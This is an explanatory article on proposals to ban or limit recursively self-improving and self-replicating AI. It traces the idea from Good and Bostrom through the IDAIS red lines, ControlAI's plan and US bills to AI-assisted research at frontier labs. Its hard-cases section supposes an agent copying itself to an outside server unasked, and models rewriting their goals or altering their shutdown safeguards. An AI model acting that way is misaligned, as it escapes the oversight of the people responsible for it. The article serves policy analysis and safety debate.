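# Proposed bans on recursively self-improving and self-replicating AI

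## What are self-improving and self-replicating AI, and why did people first want to restrict them?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes better AI, which is then better at making AI, so each round can speed up the next. Self-replication is an AI system making a working copy of itself, on the same or another computer, without a person ordering it. Since 2017, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed statements, plans and bills that would restrict one or both, and some of the later ones would forbid them outright. The argument behind restricting self-improvement goes back to a statistician writing in 1959, and the one behind restricting replication goes back to a 1986 book on molecular machines.

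Proposals often mention self-improvement and self-replication together, but improvement makes a system better while replication makes more copies of it, and either can happen without the other. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts how self-replicating software appeared in the 1960s and later spread as worms and viruses. A plain worm copies itself without getting better at anything. A company could also have one AI model design its successor, switch the old model off and repeat, which would raise quality without increasing the number of systems. The two processes can also reinforce each other, because many copies of an AI that is good at research amount to a larger research staff. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) credits that point to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about it in 1985.

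Suppose people need 24 months to build the first AI system that can design AI, and each generation designs twice as fast as whoever built it. This feedback in RSI matters, but the outcome also depends on how much work the next generation takes.

| Generation | Months, if every generation takes the same work | Months, if each takes three times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 |
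| 3 | 6 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 81 |
| Total | 45 | 195 |

In the middle column, the total stays below 48 months no matter how many generations follow. In the right-hand column, AI does all the design work after the first generation and gets faster at the same rate as in the middle column, but progress slows down. If the work doubled each time, every generation would take 24 months. So the dispute about RSI is mostly about whether AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

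### From Good's argument to Bostrom's equation

The statistician I. J. Good had the core of the idea early. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". Good's remedy concerned the machines' goals: people should give them "the aim of serving human beings". Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument that nearly everyone has since started from. It runs like this:

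1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first such machine, so it could design one better than itself. The same goes for its successor, and so on.

Good left the fourth step mostly implicit, and Chalmers spelled it out. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation ends before this condition, but *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes it.

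Good still did not want to hold the machine back. His 1965 paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building it early, and he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error does little to weaken the argument itself, which doesn't depend on when the machine arrives.

Good left open how fast this would happen. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lays out his analysis. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed matters for regulation because legislators can respond to a slow takeoff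 while it happens, but in a fast one only the precautions already in place would help. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same worry, that decisions would come faster than human institutions can deliberate.

Bostrom's model of the speed is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. In the table above, the designers' speed corresponds to optimization power and the work per generation to recalcitrance. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and then because the AI would contribute effort of its own. Past a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. Bostrom thought recalcitrance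 might also fall, because one missing insight might arrive after everything else was ready, a machine that could read well might absorb the internet quickly, or a project could simply buy more hardware. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

The crossover is harder to reach than it sounds, as an example from the reading guide shows. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. Feedback becomes strong only when a developer's product can do a large share of the developer's own work. A commenter on the guide also doubted that the easy gains would still be available at human level, since a machine able to benefit from reading the internet would probably have read most of it before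 reaching that level. This looks right in hindsight, since developers train language models on web text from the beginning.

### Diminishing returns

The main objection to both Good and Bostrom is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, put it in Bostrom's own terms. Let *I* stand for intelligence, and let the effort going into improvement be *aI* + *b*, where *aI* comes from the system and *b* from people outside it. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

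d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. That is the explosion. But recalcitrance may rise with intelligence too, as the easy discoveries run out. Replace *k* with *cI* + *d*, and as *I* gets large the fraction settles towards *a*/*c*, which is a fixed number. Intelligence still rises, at a steady pace, and nothing explodes.

Benthall then argued that recalcitrance is high, using prediction as the test case. A system can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without new evidence, which it must get from the outside world. This argument is strong for a program confined to one computer but much weaker for an AI company, which buys faster chips and gathers more data between generations. Benthall accepted that the difficulty of getting these depends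 on the surroundings, and called the argument "not a decisive" one. It also doesn't establish how far current systems are below the limits it describes.

Chalmers had addressed the same objection seven years earlier. Good's fourth step depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. With a constant 10% gain per generation, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations, so proportionality does not have to hold forever to produce an explosion.

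Chalmers replied that small differences in ability can produce very large differences in what gets built. In his example, the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was modest compared with the difference between building a computer and building nothing important. Chalmers added that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects. The speed argument seems stronger, because the Turing comparison concerns two people at one moment and gives little evidence about whether the tenth improvement to a design is harder than the ninth. Neither side had measurements, and neither could have had them before AI was doing AI research.

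Chalmers thought motives were the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion: people or machines might not want to take the next step, or somebody might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Such prevention would be roughly a ban, though Chalmers doubted that a ban could hold indefinitely. Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, who agreed that the US government would not even try to prevent an explosion, because a foreign power would then be more likely to produce one first.

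### The replicators that nobody built

The fear of replication came from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including more of themselves. He warned, in a passage Freitas and Merkle quote, that artificial "bacteria" tougher than real ones and able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The danger in this scenario, which became known as gray goo, comes from the machines multiplying and doesn't depend on their being intelligent.

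The idea reached a wide public in the spring of 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Markoff (2000) described the essay as a break with a self-congratulatory industry. Joy wanted "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up work on some self-replicating technologies altogether. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

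A group of nanotechnologists was already drafting such guidelines. The Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, held a workshop in February 1999, with Drexler among the participants, and published the first public version in June 2000. Lewis (2009) quotes the central rule: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Developers could therefore build a replicator if it could not live in the wild. The guidelines also set out safeguards, which the 2004 version kept. A replicator should depend on some material, energy source or instruction that it could get only where people deliberately supplied it. It should also store its design in a code that any copying error would scramble, so that it could not evolve. Joy joined one of the discussions and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

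The drafters considered a ban. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) granted that a fully effective ban could in theory avoid some of the risks, but warned that one that worked 99.99% of the time would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. Jacobstein thought treaties had worked better for atomic weapons partly because the raw materials were scarce, whereas carbon is everywhere. The participants as a group did not endorse a treaty.

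By 2004, Drexler's own view of the technology had changed. That year he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe exponential manufacturing", which the Foresight Institute announced as a paper addressing the fear of runaway replicators. They argued that useful manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators, and that small tools fixed in place inside a factory would do the job more simply and efficiently. They said a tool removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

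Nobody ever built the feared device, so nobody knows whether the guidelines would have prevented an accident. Lewis compares the nanotechnologists with the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, a technique that laboratories already had. The nanotechnologists were regulating a proposal that most scientists still doubted, and Lewis thought their focus on replicating machinery drew attention away from the harder question of how whatever intelligence controlled it would behave.

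The episode shows that engineers could identify a dangerous property exactly (copying in an uncontrolled environment) and separate it from the useful one (making goods in quantity). It also shows how easily people accept a restriction when they lose little by it, since by Phoenix and Drexler's account manufacturers had no use for free-living replicators anyway. Neither lesson applies as well to AI. Software needs no special feedstock to copy itself, only access to a suitable computer. And self-improvement, if it works, may be the quickest way to build the better AI developers want.

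### Asilomar again, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an AI conference at the site the biologists had used, aiming to produce principles that people in the field could share. Its panel on superintelligence included Bostrom, Chalmers, Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, according to the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers chose the principles. Before the meeting, they condensed existing reports into a draft list, surveyed the attendees and revised the list. At the meeting, small groups reworked it, and the organisers then polled everyone on each version of each principle. They kept 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants.

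Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Recursive Self-Improvement", demands "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that people have designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could bring "rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

The phrase "quality or quantity" separates self-improvement from self-replication, as Good's argument and Drexler's warning had done. The principle covers only systems "designed" to do these things, so it would seem to exclude a system that learned to copy itself without anyone intending it. The principle puts no number on "rapidly", and nothing in the list defines "strict" or specifies who would check. The organisers hoped that the principles would serve as "aspirational goals", and the loose wording probably helped to win the support of 90% of participants at a meeting where not everyone shared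 the underlying worry. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, said of a neighbouring principle that talk of imminent superintelligence was a distraction from bigger and nearer problems such as job losses.

More than 5,700 people have signed the list, and the California Legislature reprinted it in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The signatories demanded safeguards, so a developer could build a self-improving system and still comply with Principle 22 by keeping it under strict control. The later prohibitions would remove that option.

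## How did a call for safeguards become a proposed prohibition?

Principle 22 allowed self-improving AI under safeguards, but most later proposals require developers to get approval from a person or a regulator before starting the work. A few give no one the power to approve it. Campaigners made this change between March 2024 and early 2026. Governments have mostly not followed them, and as of December 2026 no country appears to have a law forbidding self-improvement or self-replication.

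### The Beijing red lines

Scientists took the first step in March 2024, at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing. The series brings together researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They agreed on a list of "red lines", limits they wanted AI never to cross whatever the benefit. The next day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about it, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, the research organisation whose project hosted the meeting.

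IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. Four concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The remaining one rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI that trains a stronger successor on its own would cross the line even if it never changed its own code.

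The Beijing line is stricter than Principle 22 in two ways. It covers any system able to do these things, even if nobody designed it to, so a developer could cross the line by accident. It also requires human assistance as well as approval. A manager who approves an automated research run and then only reads the results has hardly assisted. The scientists didn't say how much assistance would be enough.

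The scientists wanted governments to enforce the lines by registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI) or ability. Countries would get access to global markets only if their rules met a shared standard. Developers would have to show, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists acknowledged that researchers still had to work out methods for testing this. Their statement is not binding, but it put the burden of proof on developers, as most later proposals do.

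### "No AIs improving AIs"

In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. In its first stage, Phase 0, countries would immediately adopt measures intended to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions so that rivalry between states doesn't undo those measures. In Phase 2, researchers would develop a science of intelligence good enough to build powerful AI that people can control.

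One of the four safety conditions in Phase 0 is "No AIs improving AIs". The aim is to break the feedback loop behind RSI, so that AI improves only as fast as human researchers can improve it. In this short form, the rule has no exception for work that a human has approved.

Taken literally, the rule could cover much ordinary software, so ControlAI restricted it to what it called "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimization. A chess program whose rules a programmer typed out is not a found system, but a language model is, because nobody writes the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer runs a procedure called gradient descent, which adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the model makes fewer errors.

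Commenters debated the definition on the forum where ControlAI announced the plan. One thought the rule wasn't worth including because it dealt with few dangers that the other three conditions missed and would be "too unpopular to implement (or, alternatively, too weak to be useful)". The commenter preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other conditions and relied more on reacting to problems. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems had already made the rule less burdensome, since it now applied to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and left most harmless software alone. Another reader then asked whether found systems didn't include nearly all useful AI, such as ChatGPT, which would mean the rule was still onerous.

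The second reader seems right about the scope. The definition exempts hand-written software, which few people were worried about, but covers the AI industry's products. To make the rule acceptable to AI companies, ControlAI would have to let some found systems help build others, and each exception would allow some of the feedback the rule is meant to prevent. But even a very burdensome rule can be worth having if the danger is large enough. *A Narrow Path* starts by assuming that AI could cause human extinction, and a reader who accepts that will tolerate a much heavier burden than one who doesn't.

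ControlAI has since turned the plan into a lobbying campaign. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* calls for national laws against deliberately developing superintelligence and against its precursors, including automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. The group has drafted bills for the UK and the US. It reports that in under three months more than 20 UK parliamentarians, over a third of those it briefed, publicly supported its campaign. But they backed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a much broader position, so their support doesn't establish whether a ban on AI improving AI would be popular.

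### The Global Call and the Future of Life Institute

In September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, three organisations led by the French Center for AI Safety released the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It calls for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies had promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. The organisers wanted governments involved because nothing prevented a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none.

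More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the call when it launched. The campaign's website, which carries the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

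The signatories endorsed a call that mentions neither self-replication nor self-improvement. Both appear in an accompanying list of examples, and the organisers say that the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line. The example would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit it to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it is looser than the Beijing wording. It adds "significantly" and drops the requirement for human assistance, so a manager's explicit approval would be enough to comply.

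The organisers left the word "extinction" out of the call because, they said, focusing on it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. Vaguer wording had also attracted more signatories at Asilomar.

The deadline is also less strict than it first appears. In their list of next steps, the organisers suggest that by the end of 2026 a UN resolution could invite negotiations, or willing states could issue a statement launching talks on a treaty. The French version calls only for a "political" agreement, a term states often use for commitments they do not intend to be legally binding.

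The Future of Life Institute has changed its position more visibly than any other organisation involved. It organised the 2017 conference that produced Principle 22. In 2025, in its recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan, it asked for a moratorium on AI that might escape human control, including AI able to improve or replicate itself. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which dates from a January meeting in New Orleans, goes further. According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, the declaration calls for bans on self-replicating or self-improving AI architectures, and for a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists have proved it safe. Its 908 signatories include Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

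### What governments did

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible risks from the most capable general-purpose AI. A recital explains the reasons for a law and creates no duties. The act's binding articles require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not forbid replication or self-improvement. These requirements are roughly the same as the safeguards in Principle 22, except that they are legally binding.

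On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders and ministers issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are. They wrote that AI must stay "under human direction, oversight and control", but did not mention self-improvement. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification (ways for outsiders to check that a developer or state is following a rule) and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a response. Companies and regulators usually mean a response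 such as extra safeguards or a halt, while the leaders proposed a meeting of states.

Others asked for more that month. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers had done the work needed to make it safe. Brakel (2026) repeated this demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, a response to the leaders' call. A civil society statement of 24 September, "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement", made a similar request.

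All three asked for limits, not a complete ban. A limit can be partial, as in a California bill of December 2026 that would cap compute for self-improvement (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). Türk's version would end when safety research was complete, but somebody would have to decide when that was.

### The bills in Congress

The closest proposal to a legal ban on RSI is the Human Control Over AI Act from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, who gave CNBC a summary in September 2026. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would outlaw models that recursively self-improve. It would also outlaw models that rewrite their own main goals, or that alter the safeguards for containing them and shutting them down. The ban would last until federal guardrails existed and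 a new agency had approved the activity.

The agency would license the training and deployment of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors would work inside each company and report to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Khanna said he had drawn on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, not on requests from AI executives.

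In effect, the ban is a moratorium followed by licensing. Once the agency was running, a company could again build self-improving AI under strict controls, much as under Principle 22, except that the agency would define the controls and the company would have to wait for its permission. Khanna had not introduced the bill when he released the summary. On 29 September, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) still described the bill as forthcoming, and no text or bill number appears to have been published since. Without the text, it is unclear whether "recursively self-improve" covers only a model that retrains itself unsupervised or also a model that helps engineers write code for the next one.

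The evidence is weaker for another supposed ban, a five-year moratorium bill reported in June 2026. The report seems to come from a column by Forbes contributor Lance Eliot about lawmakers' interest in regulating AI that builds AI. PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems*, an automated summary of the column, gives no sponsor, bill number or legislature. Without any of those, it's better not to count the moratorium as a bill.

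The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, would not ban anything. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, responded with the bill in August, according to his office. It would direct a federal standards institute to track how far AI can research and develop later models by itself. Companies that sign agreements with the government on testing models before release would have to disclose more about their evaluations. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced". Pat Harrigan, a Republican co-sponsor, recommended it as a way to follow developments "without putting new mandates on American companies",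 in a statement from his office.

The harshest bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented on 23 September 2026, targets superintelligence itself. Sanders justified it partly by the companies' own promises. His office said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each committed to stop or pause development if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to honour this. The organisers of the Global Call had made nearly the same complaint a year earlier, and it probably best explains why people who once accepted voluntary safeguards now want prohibitions.

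*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

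The word "match" makes a large difference because superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans, while this definition starts at human level and requires only a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Based on the wording in the summary, this objection is serious, since a prosecutor could plausibly argue that a model already on sale qualifies. The sponsors could avoid much of the problem by deleting "match" and "easily be modified".

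Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. President Trump has said that the US opposes "anything to control" AI, according to Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

The table compares the main proposals. Only the two in the last rows are bills, and neither is law.

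| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who is bound | What would lift the rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | AI able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Developers, through national regulators | Approval and assistance from a person | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | Found systems improving other found systems | Developers in countries that adopt it | No set condition; the plan aims to hold for 20 years | None |
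| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | As an example only: AI able to replicate or significantly improve itself without authorization | States, and through them developers | Human authorization | None |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026 | Self-replicating or self-improving architectures | AI companies | No condition reported | None |
| Khanna's bill, September 2026 | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own controls | Developers and their employees | Federal guardrails and an agency's approval | Planned bill |
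| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | AI at or above human level across a broad range of tasks, or able to disempower humanity | Any person or company | Nothing; the separate pause ends once an agency has rules | Proposed bill |

Khanna's bill would ban a process, while Sanders and Casar's would ban a level of capability. If a company let AI run all its research but the resulting models stayed below human level, Khanna's bill would probably forbid this, while Sanders and Casar's would allow it once the pause was over and the agency had approved the models. If human researchers built a superhuman system without AI help, Khanna's bill would allow it with a licence, but Sanders and Casar's would punish the researchers with prison.

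A reader of the Global Call asked why it didn't draw its line at superintelligence, since separate bans on replication or weapons might not restrain a system that far surpassed people. A supporter replied that governments also need a line around the precursors of such a system, including self-improvement. The reply makes sense if capability can rise quickly, because a regulator who tests finished models may discover that one is over the line only after it exists. A ban on the process would apply earlier, but inspectors would have to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary work at a company whose engineers use AI every day.

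## Where could the line be drawn when AI already helps to build AI?

Engineers at the companies that train the most capable models routinely use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. By May, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted only the lines it could trace to Claude, and it thinks the true share is higher because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

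The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to convert the figure into research output. Assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Kwa found that output per researcher had more than doubled under every conversion model tried, though some colleagues at METR disagree. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, which the company thinks is somewhat too high.

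Anthropic also tried to test how well Claude chooses what to do next in research. It asked Claude to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this, but the 64% figure depends heavily on which moments Anthropic picked. In September, using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

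In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. The threshold has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress must be running at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect it to reach that speed. Automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute.

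Days later METR published an outside estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index Anthropic uses to track its models' abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic without AI would still be improving its models at perhaps 1.2 times its old pace.

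Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the finding may not carry over to messier work. Lorica also notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

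In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals, saying the company might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal met on 6 September, by the company's own measurements. The company defines an "intern" as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

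### The same companies' warnings

OpenAI also admitted in its announcement that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in an essay, writing that RSI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Both companies' chief scientists had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July statement that led to Whitesides's monitoring bill. Amodei and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind also signed it. The signatories said that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

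Critics think Anthropic's warnings make its conduct worse. In November an open letter called for resistance to the company's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who also signed, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was its "competitive advantage". The institute added that, according to the share-sale filing, Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, and that Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause unsafe development.

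In June, Anthropic wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it could be made to work, and that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that if one company stopped alone, little would change except which company was in the lead. This answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of racing, because a company can sincerely fear a process and still speed it up. That is a reason to want a rule that binds everyone, and such a rule would have to identify what everyone must stop doing.

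### Six hard cases

The table applies three of the proposed wordings to six activities. Khanna has released only a summary of his bill, so the last column is the least certain.

| Case | IDAIS: no copying or improving without human approval and assistance | ControlAI: no AIs improving AIs | Khanna: no recursive self-improvement, no changing own controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer uses a coding assistant on training code | Allowed | Forbidden, read literally | Unclear |
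| A model writes training data for its successor | Allowed if people approve and take part | Forbidden | Unclear |
| AlphaEvolve speeds up part of Gemini's training | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| An agent runs the whole research loop and a person signs off | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| A cloud service starts more copies of a model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An agent copies itself to another server unasked | Forbidden | Outside this rule | Forbidden if it counts as changing containment |

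AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs on the company's Gemini models. It found a way to make a heavily used calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini had therefore helped to build Gemini, but this self-improvement loop was weak because a 1% saving does little to speed up the next discovery. A ban that forbids strong loops but allows weak ones needs a numerical threshold, and none of the three wordings includes one.

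Training data is a hard case because it shapes how the successor behaves, yet nobody reads all of the millions of examples. A person who orders and approves a batch of data therefore knows much less about its effect than they would about the effect of changing one line of training code. The IDAIS wording does not distinguish between approving the data and approving the code change.

AI companies serve their customers by running many copies of a model. When demand rises, ordinary scheduling software starts more copies under a standing instruction from people. Human approval is harder to define when agents start other agents. OpenAI includes "subagents" launched by other agents when it counts its researchers' agents, and it is hard to see how anyone could approve each one. Approval would limit very little if approving the first agent covered all its descendants, but requiring separate approval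 for each would outlaw a common way of working. The sensible fix would be for a person to approve in advance how many copies may run, where and for how long. An agent that then copied itself to an outside server would clearly be in breach.

ControlAI's rule doesn't apply in that last case, because copying an AI doesn't improve it, but *A Narrow Path* has a separate condition against AI that can break out of its environment. The IDAIS wording covers the ability to self-copy, so a developer would cross the line before any copying happened, unless its security reliably prevented the attempt from succeeding.

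### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval is meaningful when the person has time to examine the work, understands it and can refuse it. Time is already running short. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need the whole working day to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are accepted. In a test on past changes, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat site. This is useful, but an engineer who relies on it is approving code written by Claude because another instance of Claude found nothing wrong.

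People can also lose their understanding of the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In an experiment in April 2026, the company gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. This division of labour is close to the fourth case in the table, and a manager could approve such a project after reading a two-page summary.

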